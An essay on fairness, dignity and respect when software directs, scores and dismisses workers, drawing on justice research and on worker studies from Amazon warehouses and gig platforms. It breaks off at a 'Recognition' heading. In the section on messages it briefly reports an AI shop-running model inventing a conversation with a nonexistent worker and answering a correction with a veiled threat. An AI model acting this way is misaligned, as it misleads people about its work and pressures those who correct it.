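# Dignity and interactional justice when AI systems supervise human workers

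## What fair treatment and dignity mean, and what AI supervisors do

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, evaluate or discipline workers. It developed on labour platforms such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, where software offers jobs to workers, tracks them and can close their accounts. Ordinary employers have since adopted it. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report from the EU's agency for living and working conditions, reports the highest rates of algorithmic management in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport. An AI supervisor is any automated system that directs, evaluates or disciplines workers, from a program that only counts parcels per hour to a conversational model used to explain shift changes to employees.

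Psychologists and sociologists studied how bosses treat workers long before software could supervise anyone. Much of what they found concerns whether the people in charge are polite, tell the truth and explain themselves, rather than pay and hours. Researchers studying AI at work took up these questions late. Fisher and Howardson (2022), in *Held to a Higher Standard?*, noted that this research had concentrated on whether automated outcomes are fair, with some attention to procedures and less to explanations and personal treatment.

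### A refused bonus

One scenario in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, 2022) describes an employee of a professional services firm who has worked all year towards a bonus and does not get it. The paper uses a vignette experiment, in which people read an invented situation and say how they would react. The firm holds four pieces of data on the employee. Three are objective, such as the number of sales, and one is a matter of judgement, such as her contribution to the team. In some versions her line manager analyses the data, and in others "an AI algorithm" does. She could object to the refusal on four grounds.

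Her complaint might be about distributive justice, the fairness of the outcome. Perhaps a colleague with the same sales and reviews got the money.

Or it might be about procedural justice, the fairness of the way the firm reached its decision. The standard criteria come from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal (1980), and Fisher and Howardson list six of them. A fair rule is applied consistently across people and over time, by someone with no personal stake or preconceptions. It rests on accurate information, allows mistakes to be corrected, takes account of the views of the people it affects, and meets their ethical standards. If the sales system credited two of the employee's deals to someone else and nobody will review the mistake, the procedure fails on accuracy and correction, however small the sum.

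Informational justice concerns what the firm tells her. The firm owes her an honest and reasonable explanation that comes in time to be useful and fits her case. A notice reading "not eligible this cycle" gives her almost no explanation. Interpersonal justice concerns whether the firm treats her with politeness, dignity and respect, and without improper remarks. A manager who announces the refusal in front of the whole team, with a joke about her age, violates interpersonal justice even if every figure in the file is correct.

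An employee can have one of these complaints without the others. A firm can make the right decision by a sound method but leave the employee to discover it from her payslip, or it can tactfully tell her about a decision based on mishandled data. Fisher and Howardson report that the four kinds of justice are empirically distinct and relate differently to outcomes that employers care about. In hiring, a 2017 study by Konradt and colleagues found that personal treatment mattered more to applicants' sense of a fair procedure early in the process, and explanations mattered more later.

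Interactional justice is how fairly a person feels treated by whoever makes or delivers a decision. It includes both interpersonal and informational justice, and most of the dispute about AI supervisors and respect is about this kind of fairness.

### How researchers measure respectful treatment

Robert Bies and Joseph Moag introduced the idea of interactional justice in 1986, with job applicants and recruiters as their main example. They proposed four criteria. Truthfulness means that the decision maker does not deceive the person. Justification means giving an adequate reason, especially when the news is bad. Respect means being courteous. Propriety means avoiding improper questions and prejudiced remarks. A manager who blames a lost bonus on a budget freeze that never happened violates truthfulness, even if the manager is courteous.

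Jason Colquitt, an organizational psychologist, built these criteria into a questionnaire that he published in 2001 and researchers still use widely. Nine of its twenty questions deal with interactional justice and concern the person who carried out the procedure. The four on interpersonal justice ask how far that person treated the respondent politely, with dignity, and with respect, and refrained from improper comments. The five on informational justice ask how far that person was candid, explained the procedure thoroughly, gave explanations that seemed reasonable, shared details in good time, and seemed to tailor the message to individual needs.

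Each answer runs from 1, "to a small extent", to 5, "to a large extent", and researchers average the answers for each kind of justice. An employee who answers 4, 3, 3 and 5 on the interpersonal questions scores 3.75 for interpersonal justice. Colquitt tried the questionnaire at a university and a car parts manufacturer. In both places, a model with four separate kinds of justice fitted the answers better than models that merged them into two or three.

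A score on this scale measures how the treatment felt to the worker, not whether it was right. An employee who believes the story about the budget freeze will give her manager high marks for candour, while one who gets a true but unwelcome explanation may give low marks out of disappointment. Scores also depend on expectations, so someone whose previous bosses shouted may be content with a supervisor that another worker would find cold. High scores for an AI supervisor would be good evidence that workers do not feel insulted, but much weaker evidence that nobody has wronged them.

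Colquitt wrote the scale's questions about a "he" or "she", so when software is involved, it can be unclear whom or what an employee is rating. If a program refuses a bonus and a manager passes on the news, the employee could be rating the program, the manager or the company that bought the program. Fisher and Howardson ask whether interpersonal justice is relevant to an AI system, since the idea generally refers to dealings between two people. They also cite early research suggesting that chatbots can meet some of its criteria, particularly when designers give them human attributes. A machine can easily score well on some of the questions. A scoring program that never addresses workers can't make improper remarks to them, so it could earn full marks on that item without treating anyone well.

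### Two senses of dignity and two kinds of respect

Colquitt's questions use the words "dignity" and "respect" without defining them, and leave respondents to supply a meaning. Both words have more than one.

In moral philosophy and human rights law, dignity usually means the worth that people have simply as people. Nobody has to earn it, and a poor performance review cannot reduce it, although an employer can disregard it. In *Dignity at Work* (2001), the sociologist Randy Hodson accepted this sense but spent most of the book on a kind of dignity that workers have to win and defend, which is the ability to build a sense of their own worth at work and to enjoy the respect of others. Hodson compared dozens of ethnographies, book-length accounts by researchers who had spent long periods inside workplaces. In many of them, abusive or incompetent management, overwork and tight limits on autonomy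 threatened workers' dignity. Workers protected it in ways that ranged from quiet sabotage to taking pride in a job well done, and they relied heavily on one another.

Refusing an employee a bonus does not change her inherent worth, but it can lower her standing at work, particularly if the firm posts a ranking that all her colleagues can see.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall made a similar distinction between appraisal respect and recognition respect in a 1977 article, *Two Kinds of Respect*. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's qualities or achievements. It comes in degrees, and some people deserve more of it than others. One can respect a colleague greatly as an engineer and hardly at all as a negotiator. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. It does not depend on merit, so the worst salesperson in a firm is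 owed as much of it as the best.

A bonus is a form of appraisal, so a firm can refuse one and still show recognition respect. It has judged that the year's results fell short, and it may be right. But it fails to show that respect if, for example, the employee spent two months in hospital and the formula compared her annual sales with everyone else's as though she had worked the whole year. That formula denies her individualized consideration, which means attention to the particular features of her case. Tailoring the message to her, the subject of Colquitt's last informational question, requires less. The firm can mention the hospital stay sympathetically in its letter even if the calculation ignored it.

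Workers sometimes describe such treatment as being handled like a thing. Psychologists call this mechanistic dehumanization, which Bankins and colleagues explain as the feeling of being treated as a robot or an inanimate object. They link it to earlier interviews in which people objected to "being reduced to a percentage". The scores that rating software produces in bulk are appraisals, and Darwall's distinction is a reason to be cautious about reading every low one as an affront to dignity, because a low score can be accurate and fair. Even with a perfect score, a courier may work for a platform that ignores couriers' need to eat or use a toilet.

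### What an AI supervisor does

In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin sorted the managerial uses of algorithms into six functions. They started from an older account of control, in which any employer must direct work, evaluate it and discipline workers, and found two algorithmic methods for each task.

| Task | Function | What the software does | Example |
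|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | Limits what workers can see or do | An app hides a delivery's destination until the courier accepts it |
| Directing | Recommending | Suggests a course of action | A call-centre screen proposes the next thing to say |
| Evaluating | Recording | Logs behaviour, often continuously | A scanner times the gap between one item and the next |
| Evaluating | Rating | Turns logs or customer reviews into a score | A dashboard ranks agents by the length of their calls |
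| Disciplining | Replacing | Removes a worker and passes the work to others | A platform closes a driver's account |
| Disciplining | Rewarding | Steers money or better work to high scorers | A program decides who gets a bonus |

Platforms call closing or suspending a worker's account "deactivation." Like a dismissal or suspension, it ends or interrupts the person's work, although many platforms say these workers were never employees.

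Real systems usually combine several functions, and it can be hard to tell which function a decision belongs to. Bankins and colleagues based their invented situations on the six functions, placing the bonus under rewarding and dismissal under replacing, but they noted that a promotion could count as rating or recording. Whether workers can see that a decision was made matters more for fair treatment, because informational justice presupposes that they know the decision exists. An employee who loses a bonus knows that something has happened and can ask why. Restricting often happens without workers' knowledge, so a courier whose app quietly stops showing the best-paid jobs may never learn that there was a decision to ask about.

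AI supervisors also differ in how their decisions reach workers, and the bonus case shows why that affects interactional justice. Scoring software may act alone. If an employee's score falls below a threshold, she receives a notice that somebody wrote months earlier for everyone in her position. Nobody is rude to her, but she may have no one to ask about the decision.

In many workplaces a manager delivers the software's decision. The employee deals with a person, who may be sympathetic, but she may not get an explanation, because a manager who sees only the final score cannot say what produced it. She can therefore receive interpersonal justice without informational justice, whereas a good human boss would provide both. Often she also cannot tell whether the manager had the authority to overrule the score.

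Conversational systems speak or write to the worker directly. One built on a language model could tell the employee that her bonus was refused, mention her hospital stay, answer her questions at any hour and stay courteous however angry she became. It could appear to satisfy all nine of Colquitt's questions. But if a separate program computed the score, the model's explanation may be only a plausible guess, and truthfulness is one of Bies and Moag's criteria.

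### How common these systems are

The most recent European figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, an opinion poll for the European Commission, published on 14 October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42 per cent of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21 per cent plan to. The poll defined algorithmic management broadly, as digital systems that help managers organize the workforce or support decisions about tasks, schedules, performance or staffing, including tools that only make recommendations.

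The 42 per cent covers firms that use such tools for any purpose, so it is not the share with an AI supervisor. The most common use was customer service and client relations, at 47 per cent. Monitoring of performance and productivity was at 36 per cent, and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30 per cent. EUbusiness presents the 36 per cent as a share of all the firms interviewed, whereas The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) treats these figures as shares of the firms that already use such tools. The second reading fits the numbers better, since 47 per cent of all firms could hardly use the tools for customer service if only 42 per cent use them at all. It implies that about 15 per cent of the surveyed firms monitor performance this way.

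Nine in ten companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. Forty-nine per cent said they do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. These answers suggest that the typical European AI supervisor is software whose assessment a manager passes on to the worker. But they come from employers, and a manager who "decides" may examine each recommendation closely or approve many with little scrutiny.

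Eurofound reports that in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 19 per cent of EU employees said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18 per cent that one allocates their tasks and 10 per cent that one determines their working hours. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which presents the survey's first findings for workers in general, gives slightly lower overall figures for monitoring and task allocation, but about a third of workers in financial services reported each. About 26 per cent of all respondents said that a program decides some elements of their work. Just over half of that group knew of a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with an automated decision, so a large minority had no obvious way to get mistakes corrected, which is one of Leventhal's requirements.

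A study for the Commission by the research agency Visionary Analytics found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made (reported in Euronews, 2025). Rates are far higher among people who do professional or clerical work remotely through online platforms. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) cites a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority in which three-quarters of respondents reported constant time tracking, two-thirds monitoring of their communications and half surveillance of their screens.

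These figures suggest that AI systems supervise a substantial minority of European workers and most of those on online platforms. The 2024 survey probably underestimates the current share, because firms have adopted AI quickly since then. The figures don't show how many workers have a conversational AI supervisor, because they don't separate these systems from other kinds.

### Three views of respect from software

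People who agree on these facts still disagree about what respectful treatment by such a system would require. Some think only a person can respect a worker, because respect involves recognizing someone as a person, which software does not do. Others think respectful treatment consists of conduct such as telling the truth, giving reasons and avoiding insults, so software that meets those rules treats workers with respect whatever goes on inside it. Still others think who holds power matters more than how workers are treated in each interaction. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) therefore call for collective bargaining over whether employers introduce these systems and how they design them.

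## What gig, warehouse and service workers report

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have asked workers about having software set their pace, time their pauses, score them and end their jobs. Most of these workers dealt with scoring programs, automatic notices, or managers who acted on what a program showed them. They complained that they could not get a reason or correct a mistake, and that the system did not account for circumstances anyone standing beside them could have seen. They seldom said that the software was rude. Many also liked the work, and a few liked being tracked.

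### Setting the pace

Amazon's US warehouses measure manual work in unusual detail. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on workers' own accounts of this system. For about two years from September 2020, EunJeong Cheon followed three online communities run by warehouse workers. She also interviewed 16 of their members, none of them managers, who worked at 16 different warehouses in 12 states.

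Workers log in by scanning the barcode on their badge. Every item, shelf and container has a barcode too. Software times the gaps between scans and converts them into an hourly rate. Workers told each other online that new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, had to pick just over 200 items an hour, and that the figure rose to 420 in peak season. At 420, a picker has less than nine seconds per item. Workers who fall short risk discipline, up to dismissal.

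Amazon did not always explain on the first day how it tracked workers' output. One worker wondered during the first week how managers knew the number of packages, and looked online instead of asking them. Others resented that the rate gave no extra credit for bulky or faulty items that take longer to process. When a conveyor broke down, the delay could count as the worker's own missed targets. One interviewee said that a 15-minute break counted against the rate, so people hurried afterwards to catch up. The same interviewee said that managers at one warehouse treated 99.6 per cent of the required rate as underperformance unless the worker had an excuse.

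Some of these complaints are about accuracy, and a better formula might resolve them. But workers also said, in interviews and online, that managers treated them as numbers. According to two interviewees, Amazon asks workers in short surveys at login whether their manager treats them more like a number than a person.

One worker who had helped to run a picking team said she had to stop thinking of everyone as a person because she was calculating how much the team could get through in a day. She tried to vary people's tasks, but on the busiest days she forgot, and left someone picking for ten hours without even saying hello. She blamed the volume of work and the calculations she had to do; nothing in the software stopped her from greeting a colleague. Her account suggests that a person who manages through a dashboard can come to treat workers as mechanically as the dashboard does.

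The effect of tracking may depend on what other jobs people can find. Cheon and Erickson draw on work by the sociologists Vallas, Johnston and Mommadova (2022), who argued that Amazon combines coercion with efforts to win workers' consent, and adjusts the mix to how insecure different groups of workers are. Tracking seems to work best on people who are not used to stable employment and have few alternatives.

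Labour platforms usually set the pace of work through pay, since they classify drivers and couriers as independent contractors and do not give them fixed schedules. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) covers seven companies in the United States, including Uber, DoorDash and Instacart. The organization interviewed 95 platform workers between 2021 and 2023, including 65 in Texas, where it also surveyed 127 workers.

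Uber offers drivers a "Quest", a cash bonus for completing a certain number of trips by a deadline. Cindy L., a driver in San Francisco (the names are pseudonyms), could choose $150 for 50 trips in four days, $205 for 60 or $270 for 70. She compared the payments to a video game. Daniel T., in Orange County, said that an approaching deadline made him stay out longer and accept rides with pickups as much as 20 minutes away. For Alejandro G., in Houston, driving would not have made financial sense without the bonuses.

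DoorDash offered Mae D., a courier in Portland, Oregon, $600 if she made 250 deliveries in her first two months. To reach that number, she accepted orders that lost her money, though nobody required her to. Human Rights Watch analysed 308 of her orders and found that, after car expenses, she earned $14.04 an hour with the bonus, four cents above the local minimum wage, and $8.50 without it. If she was wronged, it was mainly a matter of distributive justice, and of informational justice to the extent that a newcomer could not tell what earning the bonus would cost her.

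### Counting idle time

Amazon's warehouse system also logs "time off task" when a worker goes too long without a scan. Workers said the threshold was between two and five minutes. One said that a total of more than two hours off task would mean instant dismissal.

The records are often wrong. Scanners log people out in the middle of a job. Some work, such as restocking stations or training a colleague, involves no scanning, so it looks like idleness unless someone enters a code by hand. One worker's record showed an hour's break she had not taken.

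A manager then has to find out what happened. The worker explains the gap, which one interviewee called "bridging" dead time, and the manager either clears it or issues a warning. Cheon and Erickson call managers in this role "context probers". Managers check whether a bad figure has an innocent explanation, but they do not usually interpret how the software works or overrule it on principle.

Much therefore depends on the manager. An interviewee whose scanner had shown 20 minutes of inactivity said managers sometimes believed a worker's explanation and sometimes blamed the worker anyway. The woman whose record showed a break she hadn't taken felt lucky to get on well with management, and thought others would have had trouble. Managers can also edit the records. One worker said some managers hid hours in the system to improve their own results. Another said some used the tracking to give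 people a hard time.

Previous literature had led Cheon and Erickson to expect managers to be less involved at Amazon than they were. In an earlier study of warehouses, Craig Gent found that managers withdrew from the shop floor and left decisions to the algorithm. At Amazon, managers were very much present and supervised workers alongside a scanner system that allowed no exceptions. Managers might make exceptions, and the interviewees regarded them as the main source of unpredictability.

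This complicates the common proposal to put a human between the software and the worker. A good manager can consider a worker's individual circumstances, which the scanner can't do. But the worker has to ask for this while already under suspicion. The manager's response may depend on friendliness as much as on facts, which would violate Leventhal's rules of consistency and freedom from bias. A worker who gets on badly with the manager may be worse off than under a program that applied a bad rule to everyone.

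Workers protect themselves by exploiting gaps in the measurement. Interviewees said that a menu screen at picking stations stopped the clock, so people opened it before going to the toilet. Others kept their breaks to the few minutes that the system tolerated. Friends covered for each other by walking over to the next station and stowing a single item, so that the system still recorded activity. Their workstations had no chairs, so some sat on cases of bottled water. Several of these tricks, which an employer could call cheating, got workers only a toilet visit or a few minutes off their feet.

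France's data protection authority, the CNIL, objected to similar measurements. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's French warehouses, €32 million. The CNIL singled out three indicators that the firm took from workers' scanners. One recorded pauses of ten minutes or more, and another recorded pauses between one and ten minutes. The third, known as the "stow machine gun", flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify tracking parcels closely, but objected that measuring interruptions this precisely could force employees to justify every break. Amazon rejected the findings, called such systems standard in the industry, and reserved the right to appeal.

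The CNIL's reasoning would apply even if the data were perfectly accurate and managers were polite, because workers would still have to account for a few minutes' rest.

### Passing on customer ratings

On many platforms, customers judge workers and software enforces the result. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, described an early version of this at Uber. They collected about 1,350 items, including posts and emails from the company's support staff, from five online driver forums over nine months in 2014 and 2015. They also interviewed seven drivers at length.

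Passengers rated drivers from one to five stars, and Uber averaged each driver's last 500 ratings. Drivers needed an average of about 4.6 to stay on the app, though the requirement varied by city. Many passengers did not know this and thought four stars was a good rating, so some drivers put up signs in their cars explaining that it was a failing one. Passengers could not rate Uber separately, so those annoyed by the fare or the app could show it only through the driver's rating.

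Drivers responded with what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called emotional labour, managing their own feelings to produce the right ones in a customer. They handed out bottled water and phone chargers, and tried to judge from a passenger's manner whether to talk or keep quiet. After Uber cut fares, some stopped buying the water but worried about the effect on their ratings. When a score fell, drivers often said they had done nothing differently, and they had no way to remove ratings they considered unfair.

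According to Human Rights Watch, the grocery delivery company Shipt uses software that averages a worker's latest 50 ratings and offers the most lucrative orders to the people with the highest scores. Elizabeth S., who shopped for Shipt in Kalamazoo, Michigan, received two ratings of four stars out of five in September 2023. She made less than $150 that Sunday, instead of her usual $200 or so. Shipt rejected her appeal against one of the ratings. In Houston, a customer gave Isabel H. one star because the shop had run out of things on the list. It took her two weeks to recover, and in the meantime she fell behind on her car payments and utility bills.

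Isabel H.'s treatment violates two of Leventhal's criteria, accuracy and the chance to correct mistakes, and also fails to show her recognition respect. The customer was annoyed about missing groceries, and the software turned that annoyance into a judgement of her work without anyone asking whether she had anything to do with the missing items.

Platforms can soften these rules. Shipt says it drops each shopper's lowest rating, and in November 2022 it was testing a feature to disregard low ratings from customers who routinely gave no reason. Instacart used to offer orders first to whoever had the highest rating. In May 2022 it gave equal priority to everyone rated 4.7 or higher, and two months later it began to favour those who also completed the most deliveries.

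Customers may also mistreat the workers they rate. In the Texas survey, 54 of the 127 workers said they had suffered verbal abuse while working, 34 reported racial discrimination, and 16 reported sexual harassment or assault. The survey did not measure how many kept quiet to protect their ratings. But a worker whose next orders depend on a customer's goodwill has an obvious reason not to object to an insult, so a rating system can expose workers to disrespect even when the software's own messages are respectful.

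Other platforms hide how they calculate scores. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on an online labour platform for more than three years, using interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user. The platform's original five-star system was no longer useful because nearly everyone had close to five stars. The platform introduced a new score and kept the criteria secret, partly to make the score harder to game.

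In a 2021 summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, *Opaque Algorithms Are Creating an Invisible Cage for Platform Workers*, Rahman explained that some freelancers' scores rose after they finished a project, while others' fell though nothing had apparently gone wrong. Even the most successful freelancers could not work out the rules, and they had no way to appeal and nobody to ask. One compared it to getting a grade for a class without knowing what the teacher had graded.

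Freelancers who depended on the platform and had seen their score fall tried to persuade clients to work with them off the platform, which could get their accounts suspended. Less dependent freelancers looked for work through other channels, but found that no other platform gave them the same access to clients. Kellogg Insight, the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports that some freelancers offered a discount in return for a high rating. Others abandoned jobs that were going badly, and gave up the pay, so that the client could not rate them. Rahman pointed out that in a conventional workplace someone with a bad customer can at least talk to a manager.

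Workers do not always find an algorithmic score degrading. Lix and Valentine (2020), in *When A Bot Scores Your Karma*, spent 18 months studying a platform that organized more than 800 freelance software developers into teams. It ranked them publicly by a "karma" score and used the score to decide who worked on what. This seems harsher than Shipt's system because everyone could see the ranking, yet the developers trusted each other and were strongly engaged with their group. The score combined data on project performance with feedback from fellow freelancers, who knew what the work involved. The study shows that scoring by software can coexist with good relations at work, but not that public rankings are generally harmless, since Lix and Valentine present the platform as an extreme case and skilled programmers have more options than most couriers.

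The purpose of the score may explain part of the difference. In *Developmental or evaluative?*, Teng, Tao and Dong (2026) collected 435 valid survey responses from gig workers. They distinguished scores that give workers feedback on how to improve from scores that decide pay, task allocation or dismissal. Workers who saw their evaluation as feedback were more likely to reshape their work to get better results, and reported more learning and energy. Those who saw it as a basis for sanctions tended to adapt defensively and reported less of both. Time pressure made the defensive reaction stronger. The survey measured how workers perceived the scoring, so contented workers may have judged the same system more kindly. Still, the result matches the interviews, where two four-star reviews mattered to Elizabeth S. because they determined her income.

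### Sending messages

Uber sent its drivers a lot of information, usually by text, email or notification, and Rosenblat and Stark found that drivers distrusted much of it.

When drivers tried to log off, Uber's app sometimes showed a message saying that demand in their area was very high and asking whether they were sure. Some drivers doubted the claim, while others kept driving, sometimes even when they were very tired. Uber also sent forecasts of busy weekends and holidays, worded much like its messages about current demand, so drivers could mistake a prediction for a measurement. One driver went out after receiving a forecast, found the streets quiet, and asked why Uber had called it the biggest night of the year. A support agent replied that the company based its predictions on previous years and that they could never be completely accurate.

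That answer was reasonable, but it came only because the driver had complained. The original message fell short of Bies and Moag's criterion of truthfulness because it expressed more certainty than the company had. Drivers were similarly scornful when Uber cut fares and sent graphs meant to show that they would earn more as a result. Forum users called this "Uber math".

Maps of high fares caused the same resentment years later. Luis P., an Uber driver in Houston, told Human Rights Watch that the app showed higher fares in certain areas, but the extra money had often gone by the time drivers arrived. He said the company manipulated drivers like a puppet master. Changing demand could explain many of these cases without any intent to deceive, and drivers told Rosenblat and Stark that the higher fare sometimes disappeared because so many of them had gone there at once. But drivers pay for the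 petrol either way, and they cannot see the data that would show why the fare dropped.

Uber also withheld information that drivers wanted. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride request and did not learn the destination beforehand. Jason, a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained of driving 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. Hiding the destination has a defensible purpose, since it stops drivers from refusing passengers going to poorer districts. A driver could accept that reason and still think Uber should pay for the drive to the pickup.

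Drivers were angriest about the replies they got from support staff, some of whom worked in the Philippines and others for staffing agencies. They usually received a standard answer that did not fit their question. Some believed that a program chose the answers by searching for keywords, and called the agents "Uber's robots". Others typed "escalate to manager" in their messages, hoping to reach someone with authority. The agents had no power to negotiate and often did not understand the work, so it made little difference to drivers whether a human had sent the reply.

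A few drivers found recording helpful. Sarah, in Seattle, approved of Uber logging every route because it stopped dishonest drivers from taking passengers the long way round. Larry, who drove near Austin, Texas, once lost about half of a fare after a passenger complained about the route. He contested the decision with his own dashboard video, which showed the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber returned the money.

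The messages in these studies were mostly prewritten. A conversational AI supervisor can answer a worker's actual question, but it may get the facts wrong. For example, in 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, had a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model could order stock, set prices and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. According to Anthropic, it described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the model said it might look for another restocking service.

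In this exchange, a worker corrected a factual error and received a threat in return, which is a small example of a familiar kind of bad management. Nobody's livelihood was at stake, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Dismissing workers

Platforms deactivate workers for theft, violence and harassment, but also for low ratings, late deliveries, too many cancellations or a failed identity check, which compares a selfie with a photograph on file. Workers for Instacart and Uber have described losing access after the software failed to recognize them, and a British union has documented at least 35 Uber drivers who were apparently deactivated because of such errors. Human Rights Watch notes that facial verification programs have performed worse on women and people with darker skin, so the errors may affect these groups more often.

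In the Texas survey, 65 of the 127 workers were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, and 40 had been deactivated at least once. A third of the deactivated workers said the company gave them no explanation, and most said any explanation was unclear or not very clear. More than a third could not work out how to appeal.

Lucy M.'s case was typical of what the interviewees feared. In November 2020 the delivery company Favor, her only source of income, closed her account, alleging that she had failed to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to show that she had been there, and Favor reinstated her a week later. By then she had fallen behind on her rent. Favor corrected its mistake, which doesn't happen for many workers, but it looked at the evidence only after dismissing her.

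Nearly half of the deactivated workers in the survey said that the company eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate, but the evidence is thin. It comes from self-reports by about 20 people, and recruiters looked for respondents in places such as restaurants and airports, where they were more likely to meet workers who had got their accounts back than workers who had lost them for good. The true share of mistaken deactivations could be much lower. Even a low error rate would matter if the affected workers cannot find out what they are accused of.

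Amazon told Human Rights Watch that a human is always involved in decisions to terminate its Flex delivery drivers. In Amazon's US warehouses, a manager normally hears the worker's explanation before a warning. Accounts of those warehouses show that this involvement can range from a careful inquiry to a quick refusal to believe the worker.

Similar complaints come from other countries. Human Rights Watch interviewed dozens of platform workers for *Algorithms of Exploitation*, in places including the United Kingdom, Lebanon, India, Kenya, Mexico and the Gulf states. In *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026), it argued that companies in many countries control workers through systems that can suspend them, often without transparency or an effective remedy, while treating them as independent contractors with no right to a minimum wage or social security. Some deactivated drivers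 have gone to court.

Workers seem to miss a human supervisor most when they are dismissed. Rosenblat and Stark suggested that platforms could build trust by employing managers who know the context and can explain what the software is doing. The warehouse interviews suggest that such managers also need authority to change the outcome, and some check on how they use that authority.

### Why many drivers like the work

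Other workers speak well of working for an algorithm. In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), a seven-year qualitative study of ride-hailing by the management scholar Lindsey Cameron, many drivers said they liked the work and had choices. Most earlier research had assumed that standardized tasks and constant surveillance would make for a bad job.

Cameron's explanation begins with how the app breaks up the work. Drivers deal with the software many times in a shift, and each time they make a small, narrow choice, such as whether to accept a ride. They used these choices in two ways. Some generally followed the app's suggestions and tried to do well by its rules. Others tried to game the app by manipulating the information it received from them. Both approaches made drivers feel skilled and in control.

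Many of these drivers took pride in doing their job well, which Hodson described as part of how people achieve dignity at work, and this deserves as much weight as the complaints. They had hardly any contact with a human supervisor, which counts against the idea that a worker's self-respect always needs recognition from a boss. Some may have enjoyed not having one, because a human dispatcher can have favourites or make remarks, while the app only offers rides for the driver to accept or decline.

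Rosenblat and Stark cite a survey that Uber commissioned in 2015, in which 85 per cent of drivers named flexibility as a major reason for doing the work. Uber had an interest in that answer, but forum posts also showed drivers looking forward to high fares with something like a gambler's excitement. Cheon and Erickson mention research in which women doing gig work felt safer because the platform tracked them.

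The warehouse workers Cheon and Erickson studied had less freedom, but some took a similar pleasure in beating the system. One proudly explained that, to stow ten copies of the same book, the worker scanned one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten away at once instead of scanning and stowing each separately. The software recorded ten very fast stows. Another printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them all from one spot, which saved a lot of walking. Pickers who were given a badly spread-out route logged out, waited five minutes for the system to give it to somebody else, and logged back in for a better one.

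The last trick leaves a colleague with the bad route, and all of them help the company keep its rates high. Cameron similarly warned that the drivers' enjoyment could mask deeper problems with the job, an argument in a long debate about consent and exploitation. But a person can be right both to enjoy the work and to object to the pay.

The drivers' satisfaction is compatible with the complaints about dismissal and ratings. On an ordinary day, a driver may want only rides and money from a supervisor, and software can supply both without being intrusive. When a passenger lies or the software makes a mistake, the same driver needs someone who will listen and can act. Drivers' overall satisfaction may depend largely on how often this happens and whether they have other income when it does.

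### Who gets interviewed

Interviews are good at showing how a system affects people. They revealed that a menu screen in an Amazon warehouse stops the clock and that a courier's income can fall because a shop has run out of something, which no survey of European firms could have found. One credible worker's account is enough to show that such a thing can happen, but not how often.

The workers who agree to talk are also unlikely to be typical. Human Rights Watch found many of its interviewees through two gig workers' groups, Rideshare Drivers United and the Gig Workers Collective, and others through advertisements and personal introductions. Members of such groups may have more grievances than their colleagues, or be better at describing them. Rosenblat and Stark raised a similar concern about Uber drivers who post in forums, some of whom had gone there because they were in difficulty.

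Many warehouse workers refused Cheon's requests for interviews, even though she offered to pay them. Some did not believe that she was independent of Amazon, and most mentioned their confidentiality agreement with the company or said that they had no energy left. Thirteen of the 16 who took part were in their twenties. If the most frightened and exhausted workers are the most likely to refuse, interviews could understate the problem in warehouses, whereas recruiting through campaign groups could overstate it on platforms.

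Surveys have a similar difficulty. In Texas, 1,028 people opened the Human Rights Watch questionnaire and 476 answered at least one question. After the researchers removed ineligible, fraudulent and extreme entries, 127 responses remained. The organization says the results do not represent Texas platform workers in general.

Workers also have to guess at much of what they describe. An Amazon employee can report what a manager said about idle time, but not exactly how the software counts it, and different employees gave different thresholds. The companies could clarify many of these points, but none of the seven platforms gave Human Rights Watch any of the data it requested on matters including pay and ratings.

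Finally, the systems change faster than researchers publish. Rosenblat and Stark described Uber as it was in 2015, and Cheon's last period of intensive observation ended in June 2022, before employers had conversational models that could take over a supervisor's correspondence. None of these studies followed the same people from a human boss to a software one. Couriers dealt with unfair customers before there were apps, and foremen timed warehouse workers with stopwatches, so workers might once have said some of the same things about a person that they now say about algorithms.

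## The view that only a person can respect a worker

Suppose a warehouse dismisses a picker for spending too long off task. The scanner record is accurate, the software applied the firm's rule correctly, and a fair manager would have dismissed her too. The dismissal message is polite and gives the true reason. Some philosophers think she still has a complaint if no person made the decision. Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade people's dignity even when the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts.

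Susienka writes about judges, doctors and citizens, whose roles give them duties towards particular people. The argument applies to work only if managers with power over someone's livelihood have similar duties. This is plausible for dismissal, since a worker who is dismissed can lose her home. A company can hardly avoid such duties by not appointing a manager, so the argument can also apply to platforms where workers have none, though it may seem less plausible there.

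The case for a human decision maker combines three arguments, about recognition, individual justice and answerability. Each could fail without the others.

### Recognition

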